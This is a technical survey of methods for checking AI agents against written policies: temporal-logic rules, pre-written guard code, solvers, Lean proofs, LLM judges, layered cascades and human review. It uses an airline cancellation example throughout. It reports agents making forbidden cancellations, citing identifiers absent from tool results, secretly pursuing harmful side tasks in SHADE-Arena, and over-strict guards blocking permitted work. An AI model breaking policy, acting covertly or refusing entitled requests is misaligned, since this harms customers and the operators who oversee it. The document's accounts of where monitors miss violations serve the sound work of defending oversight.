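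∀r G( cancel(r) → O lookup(r) )

- r stands for a reservation number, and ∀r means "for every r in the trace".
- G means "at every step of the trace".
- cancel(r) is true at a step where the agent calls `cancel_reservation` on r, and lookup(r) is true at a step where it opens the record of r.
- The arrow means "if ... then". The whole statement is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false.
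- O means "once", that is, at this step or some earlier one.

Whenever the agent cancels a reservation, it must already have looked up that same reservation. If a customer has two reservations, A and B, and the agent looks up A, cancels A, and then cancels B, the trace breaks this rule because the agent never looked up B.

| Step | Event | cancel(A) | O lookup(A) | Rule for A | cancel(B) | O lookup(B) | Rule for B |
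|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up A | false | true | true | false | false | true |
| 2 | Cancels A | true | true | true | false | false | true |
| 3 | Cancels B | false | true | true | true | false | false |

The rule holds for A at all three steps. For B, it holds at the first two steps only because the agent hasn't cancelled B yet. At step 3 the agent cancels B without having looked it up, so the trace violates the rule. If the translator had left out r and written G( cancel → O lookup ), looking up A would have satisfied the rule for both cancellations, and the checker would have passed the run.

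"Once" is too weak for the confirmation clause. A customer might say yes and then write "wait, don't cancel it yet", and it would still be true that the customer once said yes. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, include an operator for this called SINCE, which requires a condition to have held continuously since an earlier event. With S for "since" and ¬ for "not", the confirmation rule becomes:

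∀r G( cancel(r) → ( ¬withdraw(r) S yes(r) ) )

Here the customer must have said yes to cancelling r and must not have withdrawn it since.

Both rules depend only on the past, so a program can evaluate them when the agent proposes the call. A duty depends on what the agent does later, such as the requirement to transfer the customer to a human if the agent cannot handle a request. In temporal logic this is G( cannot_help → F transfer ), where F means "at this step or some later one". The agent might still make the transfer while the conversation is open, so a program can detect a violation only by auditing the finished trace, not at a gate.

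### Guard code written in advance

ToolGuard translates the policy into checks once, before the agent goes into service. A language model extracts the clauses that apply to each tool and reviews them. It sets aside any clause that cannot be decided from the call's arguments, the conversation and the other tools, and explains why for a human reviewer. For each remaining clause, it writes example requests that comply with or violate the clause, then turns each example into a test with made-up tool results. In one test of seat availability, a customer tries to book three economy seats on a flight, but the look-up tool reports only two available. The model then writes a guard function for each clause and revises it until the function passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts.

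When the agent is deployed, each tool's guards run just before every call to that tool. If the call fails a guard's check, the agent receives an explanation and has to reconsider. Rabinovich and colleagues built their near-miss detection on this guard code.

Zwerdling and colleagues tested the stages separately. They mapped the policy to the airline's 14 tools by hand and compared the models' mappings with theirs. Of the passages GPT-4o selected for a tool, 88% belonged to it, but the model found only 77% of the passages it should have selected. Missing passages are the more serious problem because a reviewer can see and delete a clause that doesn't belong, but can't see one that is missing. ToolGuard's review screen therefore shows which parts of the policy no clause covers. When the researchers added unrelated rules to the policy document, a score combining the two percentages fell from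 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73.

The ToolGuard researchers checked the guard code with 61 tests covering the six tools that change data. Guards written by GPT-4.1 from the hand-made mapping passed 82% of the tests on average, and guards written from an automatic mapping passed 75%. The guards failed more often on requests they should have allowed, which the researchers attribute to faulty code that never ran to the end. Newer models seem to do better. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned the airline policy into 16 rules in a single request, and the rules gave the expected verdict on 32 of 33 hand-written cases, though these cases differed from ToolGuard's.

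The last test ran an agent with and without the guards on the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Without guards, the agent got 5 tasks right in all ten attempts, and with them it got 11. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised the number only to 6. The choice of tasks probably favours ToolGuard, because an agent can pass many of them by doing nothing, so a guard that wrongly blocks permitted calls would do little harm to the score. The other 28 airline tasks would have been a better test of wrongful blocking, especially as the guards failed more often on permitted requests.

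ToolGuard also cannot detect when an agent refuses a cancellation the customer was entitled to, because the agent makes no tool call and so no guard runs.

### Temporal rules over a whole trace

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, start from rules that someone has already written in temporal logic. The same rules can score a finished trace or, where they can be decided early, check each call before it runs. Each rule has a weight, and the score for a trace is:

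compliance score = 1 − (weight of violated rules / weight of all rules)

Suppose an airline gave the eligibility rule a weight of 3 and the look-up and explicit-yes rules a weight of 1 each. The forbidden cancellation, made after a look-up and a yes, would score 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If the airline added ten more rules of weight 1 and the agent followed them all, the same cancellation would score 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. The score is useful for comparing agents, but a high score doesn't rule out serious violations, so an operator also needs the list of violated rules, which AgentLTL reports.

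Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve artificial procedures, at difficulty levels that required 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like `tool_a`, so a model could not rely on general knowledge. Without intervention, the models' average scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. In one version of the test, a program blocked each violating call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it. Five of the seven models scored higher in this version, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved the most, from 0.60 to 0.87.

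Agents had the most trouble with the order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of its runs but satisfied only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls. A program derived the rules for each task from a correct trace it had generated. In a live service, people would have to write the rules from the policy, and the study did not test rules written that way.

### A rule for answers without a reference

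One of AgentLTL's rules checks the agent's final answer without knowing what the right answer is. It requires every identifier in the answer to have appeared in some tool result:

for every e in ent(answer): e is in out(trace)

Here ent(answer) is the set of identifiers, file paths and numbers that a program finds in the answer, and out(trace) is the set it finds in the tool results. If the airline's agent tells a customer that flight HAT123 has seats, but HAT123 doesn't appear in any tool result, the answer violates the rule.

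For this test, Elkoussy and Perez had three models answer 160 questions about where to find a function or class in 16 public software projects. The models could list folders and open files. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest, answered about half the questions correctly, but under the ordinary instructions none of its correct answers satisfied the rule. The researchers think the large models were answering from memory, since accuracy was lower on less popular projects. Memory can't supply a customer's reservation number, so an unsupported identifier is probably a more serious warning sign for an airline's agent than in this test.

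An answer can satisfy the rule and still be wrong. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, satisfied it in 52% of its answers, but only 3.4% of its answers were both correct and supported. The program checks only whether an identifier appears in the tool results, so "I have cancelled HAT123" passes even if the agent only looked up the flight. A promise of "a full refund" passes because it contains no identifier. Refusals also pass. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to answer only from the files or decline, the two larger models satisfied the rule more often, but most of the improvement came from refusals.

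The rule can also raise false alarms, for example when an agent correctly adds two fares and quotes a total that doesn't appear in any tool result.

Elkoussy and Perez compared the rule with an LLM judge that read the whole trace. The two agreed on 77.6% of the answers, but with a kappa of only 0.09. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers as supported and the rule accepted 20.9%. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient. However, their percentages imply that the rule rejected about 60% of the answers the judge accepted, which doesn't fit that conclusion well. Either the judge was too lenient with those answers or the rule was too strict, and the figures don't show which.

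### Searching for contradictions with a solver

A language model can write ordering rules as well as guard code, but someone then has to check the rules. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this by having a model translate the same text into two forms. The first is a list of case-specific checks on the trace, such as "no call to `cancel_reservation`" or "a look-up before any cancellation". The second is a "world model", which states for each tool what must be true before a call and what becomes true after it.

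A program turns the checks and the world model into logical formulas and gives them to Z3, a constraint solver, which searches for values that make a set of formulas true. The solver first looks for a trace that passes all the checks but breaks a precondition in the world model. For the uninsured economy ticket, the list of checks might require only a look-up before the cancellation, while the world model requires an eligible ticket. The solver would then return a look-up followed by a cancellation, showing that the two translations disagree. A language model decides which translation is wrong and proposes a correction, and the search runs again. Later the solver looks for a trace that the world model allows but that fails exactly one check, because that check may be too strict.

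Anand and colleagues used this method to build a benchmark from six manuals, including the airline policy and a cabin safety guide of more than 16,000 words. GPT-5.4 wrote 703 draft cases, of which 285 survived, including 57 of the 80 airline cases. The researchers read all the cases that passed the automatic stages and removed 12 with faults such as requiring an exact string. They found none in which both translations contained the same invented rule.

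Each of six models then ran the 285 cases five times. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76% were omissions, where the agent never made a required call or a call that an ordering rule refers to.

MANTRA's checks would not fully suit a live service, because the model writes them for a case whose facts it has invented. For example, the check "no call to `cancel_reservation`" is right because the ticket in that case is ineligible. The world model would transfer more easily, since it describes what each tool requires in general. The search covers only traces of up to 16 calls, so it would miss a contradiction that needs a longer trace.

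### Proving that the code matches the specification

A solver can detect contradictions between two translations, while a proof can establish that one follows from the other in every case. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A language model translates each rule into a formal specification, then writes the checking code and a proof that the code gives the verdict the specification requires on every possible input. If Lean accepts the proof, a person only has to compare the specification with the policy, without reading the code.

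Their example is a retail rule that refunds for a cancelled order must go back to the original payment source. The specification allows a refund exactly when the two accounts are the same, and the proof establishes that:

for all accounts s and t: check(s, t) passes ⇔ s = t

The symbol ⇔ means that each side is true whenever the other is. The proof is trivial for such a short rule but would be more useful for the cancellation precondition, where code could easily test "less than 24 hours" instead of the specified "no more than 24 hours".

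The main test used the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, in a mode where the agent receives all the customer's information at the start. Without checks, Qwen3-30B completed 32.2% of the tasks. With Lean checks it completed 83.8%, close to the 87.7% it achieved with human-validated Python checks. A service could therefore use proved checks without losing much performance.

However, most of the improvement came from sources other than the policy. Checks based on the policy alone raised the completion rate only to 42.1%. The researchers then read some failed runs and added rules that the policy lacked, which raised the rate to 71.1%. The remaining gain came from a small language model that read each request and listed the tool calls it seemed to need.

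One of the added rules required the agent to add exactly 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, as the benchmark expected, although the policy allowed any amount up to 2 GB. An agent that added 1 GB would comply with the policy but fail the task. Bhat and colleagues describe the policy as incomplete, and the new rule did help agents finish tasks. As a compliance check, however, it would wrongly flag an agent that added 1 GB.

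Sankar and colleagues extend the proof to ordering rules. Their system, LEANGUARD, checks each proposed call against a policy written in Lean, with operators such as ONCE and SINCE, and they proved that it evaluates these operators correctly on every history. Their policies for the airline, retail and telecom domains contain 45 rules in 583 lines. In 1,390 runs without LEANGUARD, agents made at least 33 data changes that these rules forbid, and with it running they made none. The proof guarantees that agents make no forbidden changes as long as the records are accurate and every call goes through the check.

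### What the proof leaves out

These proofs show that code meets a specification, but they can't show that the specification matches the policy. If the translator of the cancellation policy leaves out the requirement that the insurance cover the customer's reason, the specification will allow any insured passenger to cancel. Lean will accept a proof that the code meets this specification, and an insured passenger who has changed their mind will be able to cancel.

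*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that a complete guarantee would require the text and the formal policy to allow the same actions in every state the system can reach. No program can check this directly, because the text is too ambiguous to have an exact meaning to compare with. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Two of LEANGUARD's 45 rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and they alone stopped 164 calls, yet the proofs hold for them as they do for the other 43.

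These errors can be ordinary. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports an audit of programs that labelled 300 stored runs from τ-bench. One rule depended on whether the customer had named a booking. The program looked for the exact six-character reservation code, but customers usually describe the trip instead. When a customer said "New York", the program treated a booking from JFK airport as unnamed. In the retail runs, a program counted an order number as a write when it appeared in a profile look-up. Proving these programs correct would not have caught the mistakes if the specification contained them too.

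The proofs are still useful despite this objection, because a short specification is easier to read than the code behind it, and a person who knows the airline's business might well notice that the reason for cancelling is missing. But the guarantee depends on how well someone checks the specification, and checking gets harder as the policy gets longer.

### Comparing translations in two languages

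A second translation can help find such mistakes if it doesn't repeat them. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* that asking a language model for many translations and keeping the most common one is not enough. In their example, a function has to return the last position at which a list of numbers falls, or −1 if it never falls. Of 30 translations by one model, 5 were correct, but 8 shared a mistake that allowed −1 as an answer for any list, so choosing the most common translation selected the mistake.

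The method makes the model express the task in two artificial languages. It starts with ten draft translations in ordinary logic and cuts them into fragments, which become the vocabulary of the two languages. A solver chooses the cuts so that each draft has a different grammatical structure in the two languages, which prevents the model from copying the structure of one version when it writes the other. The model then writes ten specifications in each language, and the method accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

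Dai and colleagues tested this on two collections of programming tasks with three model settings. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the reference outputs and rejected the outputs of a set of faulty programs. The table averages the results over the three settings and uses the more lenient of their two main thresholds for cases the solver could not finish.

| | HumanEval+ (easier tasks) | LiveCodeBench (harder tasks) |
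|---|---|---|
| Correct among all usable translations | 36% | 21% |
| Correct among those accepted by choosing the most common | 58% | 44% |
| Correct among those accepted by the two-language method | 67% | 58% |
| Tasks with an accepted translation, most common | 73% | 49% |
| Tasks with an accepted translation, two-language method | 30% | 9% |

The paper's main results are relative gains of 12.0% and 42.9% over the strongest alternative. Accepted specifications that allowed all the correct outputs also rejected more faulty programs, 98.6% compared with 92.8% on the easier tasks and 96.2% compared with 78.3% on the harder ones.

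These are real improvements, but a third of the accepted specifications on the easier tasks were still wrong. The method also accepted no specification for most tasks. This is partly reasonable, because the first drafts included a correct translation for only 39% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones. Using two languages reduced shared mistakes modestly. On the easier tasks, two wrong specifications were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time when they were in the same language and 21.9% when they were in different languages. On the harder tasks, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%.

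A company policy may be harder to handle than either collection. The researchers could measure correctness on the programming tasks because those come with reference outputs, but an airline has nothing similar for its clauses. The versions in both languages are also built from fragments of the same drafts. If every draft leaves out the customer's reason for cancelling, both final versions will probably omit it too, and so they will agree. In most of the tasks where the method accepted only wrong specifications, the drafts had contained no correct one.

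Disagreement among specifications may be more useful to a policy's owner than agreement. One task was to check whether a word or any of its rotations occurs in another, but its description did not cover an empty word. Eight of the ten specifications in one language gave one answer for this case, and all ten in the other language gave the opposite answer. A similar disagreement could alert the airline that its 24-hour clause is unclear. Dai and colleagues report only this one example, so it isn't clear how often disagreement comes from an ambiguity rather than a mistake.

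### Clauses that resist translation

Some clauses are difficult to translate into checks however many attempts a model makes. "Be courteous" doesn't refer to a tool call, and the database doesn't record whether the agent complied. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) gives an idea of how much of a policy this can affect. It examines an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had written checks by hand for 23 of the rules. A language model covered more by writing checks in Cedar, a language for access rules. But Cedar can only deny tool calls, so it has no effect on what an agent tells a patient or doctor.

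The rule "Make a reasonable effort to find another flight before transferring the customer" refers to actions that the trace records, so an operator could replace it with one that a program can easily check, such as "search for flights on at least two dates". But an agent could satisfy the new rule with two pointless searches, and an agent that found a good flight on its first search would break it. The replacement may still be worthwhile if the airline tells the agent about it and accepts it as the rule. If the policy keeps the old wording, the check will give wrong results in some cases.

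Translating a vague clause into a strict check can make agents less helpful. Bhat and colleagues tried their method on a set of safety tests in which one rule told agents not to call tools before obtaining "the necessary information", without specifying what was necessary. The generated checks tended to block calls in unclear cases, and agents became less helpful on requests they could have fulfilled safely.

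A program can check only part of the rule requiring an explicit yes. It can easily check that a yes came before the cancellation, but deciding whether "I suppose so" is a yes requires interpretation. LEANGUARD assumes that the customer confirms on a separate screen, which records the yes as an event tied to one particular action. This seems the better solution where an operator can change the software. In the experiments, a language model simulated the screen, and an audit found that it had sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly. The proofs don't cover the recording of confirmations.

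Clauses that need interpretation every time usually go to a person or an LLM judge instead, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a language model this way before each write. Temporal logic can include such a verdict, since AgentLTL lets a rule use any function that returns true or false. For example, G( reply → courteous ) is a valid formula, but someone must supply the function that decides whether a reply is courteous. If that function is a language model, the program will apply the rule exactly, but its results will include any mistakes the model makes about courtesy.

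## The stages of a layered check

A program can check whether a ticket was insured, but it can't decide whether "I suppose so" meant yes. A language model can attempt both questions, but it costs more to run and sometimes gets the easy question about insurance wrong. A layered check therefore runs the programs first and leaves only the remaining questions to a model or a person. Published designs divide the work differently, but most of their parts fit into five stages.

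| Stage | Input | Possible verdicts | Cost | Errors it catches | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and permission checks | Proposed call, the tool's declared arguments, access rights | Allow, reject | Negligible | Malformed calls, tools the agent may not use | Well-formed calls that the policy forbids |
| Clause checks | Trace or database, coded clauses | Pass, violation, undetermined | Negligible once written | Breaches of coded clauses | Mistranslated clauses, clauses nobody coded |
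| Evidence preparation | Trace | None, only a shorter record | One or more readings by a model | Oversights caused by long traces | Its own omissions |
| LLM judge | Clause, evidence | Complied, violated, undetermined | Thousands of tokens per call | Some breaches that need interpretation | Its own misreadings, facts missing from the evidence |
| Human review | Policy, trace, reason for referral | Same as the judge | A person's time | The judge's false alarms, doubtful cases | Violations in runs that nobody refers |

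The forbidden cancellation would pass the format and permission checks, because the agent has access to `cancel_reservation` and the reservation number is genuine. These checks catch simpler mistakes. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) describes a verification harness for in-car voice assistants, which is a layer of checking software around the model. The harness rejects a call to open the window `FRONT`, because the tool accepts only names such as `DRIVER` and `PASSENGER`. It also blocks any call containing an identifier that no earlier tool result returned.

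The clause checks would catch the cancellation, since the ticket meets none of the four conditions. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), each gate is a short program that receives the tool's name, the arguments and the state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". The gates run in a fixed order, and the first rejection stops the call and gives the agent a reason. Of the four gates tested, the one for cancellation eligibility produced most of the improvement in completed tasks. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead, so a software fault doesn't block permitted calls, but a gate that crashes on unusual bookings fails to check them.

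If the passenger had been insured, an LLM judge could decide whether the insurance covered the reason they gave. The judge in *PolicyGuard* receives the proposed write, the policy and the conversation. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the write. It has no "undetermined" verdict. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, uses LLM judges only for questions that a program cannot answer from the trace or the system's state.

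One stage of a layered check can use a thousand times as many tokens as the stage before it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, measured this in a system that automatically rewrites the instructions of agents, mostly ones that review contracts. Simple string and count checks on a proposed change took almost no computation, and a language model's review of it used about 10,000 tokens. Testing the change on a full set of cases used tens of millions. The test was worthwhile, because six of the 13 rejections and reversals in the system's log were harmful changes that had passed both earlier stages. But the test relied on labelled cases. A live service without reference answers has no equivalent, so its human reviewers are more important.

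### Three published designs

Bouchekir and colleagues built their harness for CAR-bench, a benchmark of in-car assistants. A language model first translates the car's written policy into rules, some of which a program can execute. Under one clause, an assistant that turns on the air conditioning must also close every window more than 20% open. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. If the assistant's draft only turns on the air conditioning, a program computes the car's resulting state, finds two windows above 20%, and returns the two missing calls for the assistant to add.

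Another 25 programs check the same draft. One holds the air-conditioning call until the agent has read the window positions, which prevents a near-miss. The programs mark each finding as hard if it is certain and advisory if it is not. Hard findings go straight back to the agent, while an LLM critic reviews the advisory ones and discards any that are unconvincing. The agent revises its draft and the checks run again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The design has no human reviewer, although some actions need the driver's consent.

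In the official test, the agent attempted 30 tasks three times each. With the harness, it succeeded at least once on 80.0% of the tasks, compared with 66.7% for the organisers' baseline. It succeeded all three times on 53.3%, compared with 50.0%, a difference of one task. It did worst on tasks where it had to decide whether to ask the driver a question, because a program can't determine from the trace whether it should have asked. The harness used 362,000 tokens per attempt instead of 82,000, and each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, which is a long wait in a conversation. These results are for the whole harness, so they don't show whether the critic helped enough to justify the tokens and time it added. *VReAct* (2026) notes the same problem in other systems, which combine structural checks that need no model calls with a model's judgement and report only the combined effect.

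*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents answer questions from databases and documents. Runs are scored in stages, and a run must pass each stage to reach the next. The scorer first repeats the agent's tool calls and compares the results with the expected ones, using an LLM judge when the comparison is inconclusive. A judge then decides whether the final answer is supported by the tool results and agrees with the reference answer. Finally, a program checks that the agent consulted no source that the task's policy rules out.

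Only the test for support and the policy check would work in a live service, since the rest needs reference answers. The policy check is also easier than checking most of the airline's clauses, because VAKRA's policies only restrict which tools and documents an agent may use. But if the policy check covers only runs that passed the earlier stages, it misses the violation when an agent opens a forbidden document and then gives a wrong answer. The scoring page of IBM Research's *VAKRA* lists the policy check first, which seems the better order for an operator who cares about compliance.

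In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) ranks checks on a five-level ladder instead of running them in sequence. The ladder is for coding agents that repeat a task until a check stops them.

| Level | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic test | A program's exit code, a known correct output |
| 2 | Rule on the text | A required format, a policy |
| 3 | Evidence from use, often delayed | Tests, a customer's response |
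| 4 | LLM judge | A score on a list of criteria |
| 5 | Human checkpoint | A person's approval |

Macedo's main advice is "do not pretend that level 4 is level 1". Macedo classified a public collection of 50 such coding loops by hand and found that 35 relied mainly on levels 1 and 2, 11 on an LLM judge, and one on a person. Human approval was part of 36% of them. An airline could probably rely on programs to do the checking less often, because software tasks often come with tests. Level 1 also includes comparison with known correct outputs, which a live service doesn't have.

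This ladder ranks checks by how well they run unattended, so people are at the bottom. In a layered check they come last because they are expensive, but their verdict usually counts for more than the judge's. Yin, whose own scale ranks checks by the source of the condition they test, warns that papers on "layered verification" make one another seem more credible even though their layers measure different things. For example, a check can rank high on Macedo's ladder and still test the wrong condition, as when a program at level 2 applies a mistranslated cancellation clause.

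### When a program and a judge disagree

In the in-car harness, the critic may confirm or discard advisory findings, which are uncertain, but it cannot add findings or override hard ones, which are certain. The only findings it can wrongly discard are therefore advisory. Wahi states the rule more generally: "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse".

The rule makes sense for clauses that a program can decide exactly. If the database shows that the ticket was ineligible, a judge that approves the forbidden cancellation has either misread the facts or accepted a persuasive explanation. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into gates. It attributes 30 of 77 disagreements to an LLM judge's mistakes on structural clauses, which a program can check, but the programs weren't necessarily right in the other 47.

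Mishra and colleagues found that a judge can also report violations that did not happen. They trained a model to provoke violations in a booking assistant, and the judge's count of writes without confirmation rose from 133 to 302 during training. A program that checked for the same violation found no cases. This is a reason to also let a program overrule a judge that reports a violation, at least on the clause that the program decides.

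The objection is that the program may be wrong. If the translator leaves out the 24-hour clause, the gate will reject every cancellation by an uninsured economy passenger who booked that morning. A judge with the written policy might recognise the mistake each time, but under this rule it cannot overrule the gate. Such errors can affect many runs, as LEANGUARD's two over-strict rules did. In a milder example from Wahi, the written instructions allowed up to four edits and three examples per change, but a program rejected anything with more than two edits or one example. At least two of the 13 logged interventions rejected work for this reason.

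In the in-car harness, a mistranslated clause could change the assistant's actions, because a hard finding sends the draft back for revision and often supplies the calls to add. For example, the assistant might close windows that the policy allows to stay open. The harness has some protection against faulty checks. A rule becomes advisory if the program cannot validate the arguments of the call it requires, and a check that crashes adds no findings. The harness also drops a finding that requires actions the agent has already removed in revision, so that two conflicting checks don't send a draft back and forth. But none of these protections detects a rule that runs properly and tests the wrong condition.

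Hard findings are also not binding. If any remain after the last round, the agent gets one more chance to revise, and the published procedure then releases the draft without checking it again. An operator who wants them to be binding would need to add a final check that can stop the action.

*AskALCF* (2026), a support system for users of a supercomputing centre, takes a more flexible approach to deciding where to send a question. The judge may override the program only if the program relied on a weak rule. This approach was right on 71% of 45 held-out questions, compared with 64% for the rules alone. But the judge alone also scored 71%, so the test doesn't show that distinguishing weak rules from strong ones helped.

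To address this objection, an operator could treat a check as hard only if its clause needs no interpretation and its code has passed tests on both permitted and forbidden requests. The judge could not overrule the program's rejections, but it could still read them and refer suspicious ones to a person, who could release the call and correct the code. The customer would then have recourse against a mistaken rejection.

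### A cascade in numbers

Suppose an airline's agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are violations. Program checks catch 120 of these and raise no false alarms. An LLM judge reads the remaining 9,880 outputs, which consist of 80 violations and 9,800 compliant cases. It has a recall of 50% and flags 5% of compliant cases by mistake. These figures are invented, but they show how the stages interact:

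- violations the judge flags: 80 × 0.50 = 40
- compliant cases the judge flags: 9,800 × 0.05 = 490
- cases people receive: 40 + 490 = 530
- violations that escape: 80 − 40 = 40

If the reviewers make no mistakes, the airline finds 160 of the 200 violations, a recall of 80%. Only about one in 13 of the cases they read is a violation, but if they had read 530 randomly chosen outputs from the 9,880, they would have found only about four violations.

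The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of outputs that are violations. In general, if N is the number of outputs, p the base rate, r the programs' recall, j the judge's recall and f its false-alarm rate:

cases for people = N × [ p(1 − r)j + (1 − p)f ]

violations that escape = N × p(1 − r)(1 − j)

With the same checkers as before, this gives:

| Base rate | Violations caught by programs | Cases for people | Violations among those cases | Violations that escape |
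|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 800 | 400 (50%) | 400 |
| 2% | 120 | 530 | 40 (7.5%) | 40 |
| 0.2% | 12 | 503 | 4 (0.8%) | 4 |

When the agent improves and violations fall from 2% to 0.2%, the reviewers' workload drops by only 5%, because nearly all the cases they read are false alarms. They now read about 126 cases for every violation they find. Halving the judge's false-alarm rate would reduce their workload far more, from 530 cases to 285 at the 2% base rate.

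Reducing the number of violations that escape is a separate problem. If the judge's recall rose to 75%, 20 violations would escape, and reviewers would have only 20 more cases to read. Writing enough program checks to catch 160 violations instead of 120 would also reduce the number that escape to 20, and reviewers would have slightly fewer cases to read than before the change.

A judge's actual recall may be well below 50%. If it caught only one violation in five, the rate in the title of *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on judges of transaction agents in live use, 64 violations would escape. The 50% also has to hold for the violations the programs missed, which may be harder to catch than average. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tests whether rules and judges tend to miss the same cases.

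*AgentTrust* (2026) tested a real combination of rules and a judge, though on dangerous actions rather than breaches of company policy. On 630 actions, the rules alone missed 6.1% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the harmless ones. Adding a judge that intervened only when its confidence was high reduced the misses to 0.9% without more false alarms. This is much better than the invented judge's result, but it depends on how well the judge's confidence matches its accuracy. Mohammadi's step judge, for example, was very confident in a verdict that missed a false claim.

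### Preparing the evidence

A judge that rereads the whole trace for every clause is expensive and can overlook details in a long trace. *Write Once, Check Many* separates reading from judging. A writer model reads each trace once, without seeing any policy, and produces a ledger, which is a factual account of the agent's actions and their results. It is instructed not to make judgements. A reader model later receives the ledger and one policy, but not the trace, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. An airline could therefore check last year's runs against a new rule without rereading the traces.

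The researchers tested ledgers on 900 stored traces from τ-bench, τ²-bench and SHADE-Arena, a suite in which some agents secretly carry out a harmful side task. The policies ranged from simple prohibitions to rules that combine several facts, such as not emailing an address that never appears in the user's messages. Accuracy here means AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violating run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen compliant one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

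The best ledgers were prose accounts of about 1,100 tokens. A 12-billion-parameter model detected violations significantly better from these ledgers than from full traces on four of the eight groups of policies, with no detectable difference on the other four. On SHADE-Arena's combined rules, its AUC was 0.777 with ledgers and 0.706 with full traces, while a 31-billion-parameter model reached only 0.713 with full traces. Most of the gain from ledgers came from the rule about email addresses. With false alarms limited to 10%, the smaller model with ledgers caught 60% of violations of the combined rules, and the larger model with full traces caught 45%.

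How many tokens a ledger saves depends on how often an operator reuses it. Checking one policy against a SHADE-Arena trace takes about 30,000 tokens with the full trace and 2,100 with an existing ledger. Checking eight separate policies took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with ledgers, including the tokens used to write them, and 240,000 without. On τ-bench's shorter traces, ledgers saved about half the tokens. Writing a ledger for a single policy uses more tokens than it saves, but there is usually a net saving from the second policy on. The advantage largely disappears if an operator can put all the policies into one prompt.

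If the writer leaves out a fact, every later check misses it. One type of ledger merged ten purchases into a single line and lost the amount that a spending limit depended on. In τ²-bench, where customers can also use tools, ledgers often failed to record who had acted, so the reader blamed the agent for the customer's actions. For agents that operate a computer, the AUC was 0.770 with ledgers and 0.896 with full traces, because the evidence was hard to find in long files and command outputs.

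Ledgers also did worse than full traces on two policies about what a message said, with an AUC 0.127 lower. This matters for the airline's confirmation clause because a ledger's writer may record "I suppose so" as "the customer confirmed", and the reader cannot reconsider whether it was a yes.

Program checks work better on the original records than on ledgers. On τ-bench policies about a single action, a script that listed every tool call with its arguments scored 0.963, compared with 0.938 for the ledgers. However, the script had access to some arguments that the ledger writer did not see. The researchers advise operators to keep the raw traces and have a person read them before any decision with serious consequences.

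If the policy is known in advance, a model can select evidence for each clause instead. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for agents that use a web browser. Its Universal Verifier judges whether an agent completed its task, not whether it followed a policy. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each success criterion and examines only the most relevant ones. Checking a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes about 65 language model calls.

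On 140 runs, the verifier's agreement with human labels reached a kappa of 0.64. An older method that puts up to 30 screenshots into one prompt reached 0.43 with the same model. Some of the difference comes from better-written criteria, so it is hard to tell how much selecting evidence contributed.

### What human reviewers see

In the cascade, people received every case that the judge flagged. An operator can also refer cases to people when a judge returns "undetermined" or when several judges disagree. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examines the use of several judges for a system that translates questions into database queries. Three models judge each answer, and people decide the roughly 10% of cases on which the models disagree. On the remaining cases, kappa was 0.79, compared with about 0.7 for any one judge. The three judges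 together cost $31 per 1,000 questions, while the most expensive one alone cost $30.

Some of this improvement comes from removing the difficult cases before measuring agreement. If all three judges make the same mistake, no person will see it. The method would also send about 1,000 of every 10,000 outputs to reviewers, nearly twice as many as the cascade.

Reviewers may also judge a case differently if they know the checker's verdict. Rosset and colleagues tested this by having at least two outside annotators label each of 106 browser runs. They first judged each run without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict, then saw its verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

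After they saw the verdict, their agreement with the verifier rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63. They changed 34 (16.6%) of their judgements on whether the task had succeeded. Of these changes, 33 brought them into agreement with the verifier, 31 from success to failure and two from failure to success. The other change brought them into disagreement with it.

Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had passed a run in which the agent found a list of maps but never gave it to the user. In another, the agent had to find the cheapest car that met certain conditions, and the verifier found a cheaper one in the search results than the agent chose. Both mistakes are easy to confirm from the record once pointed out.

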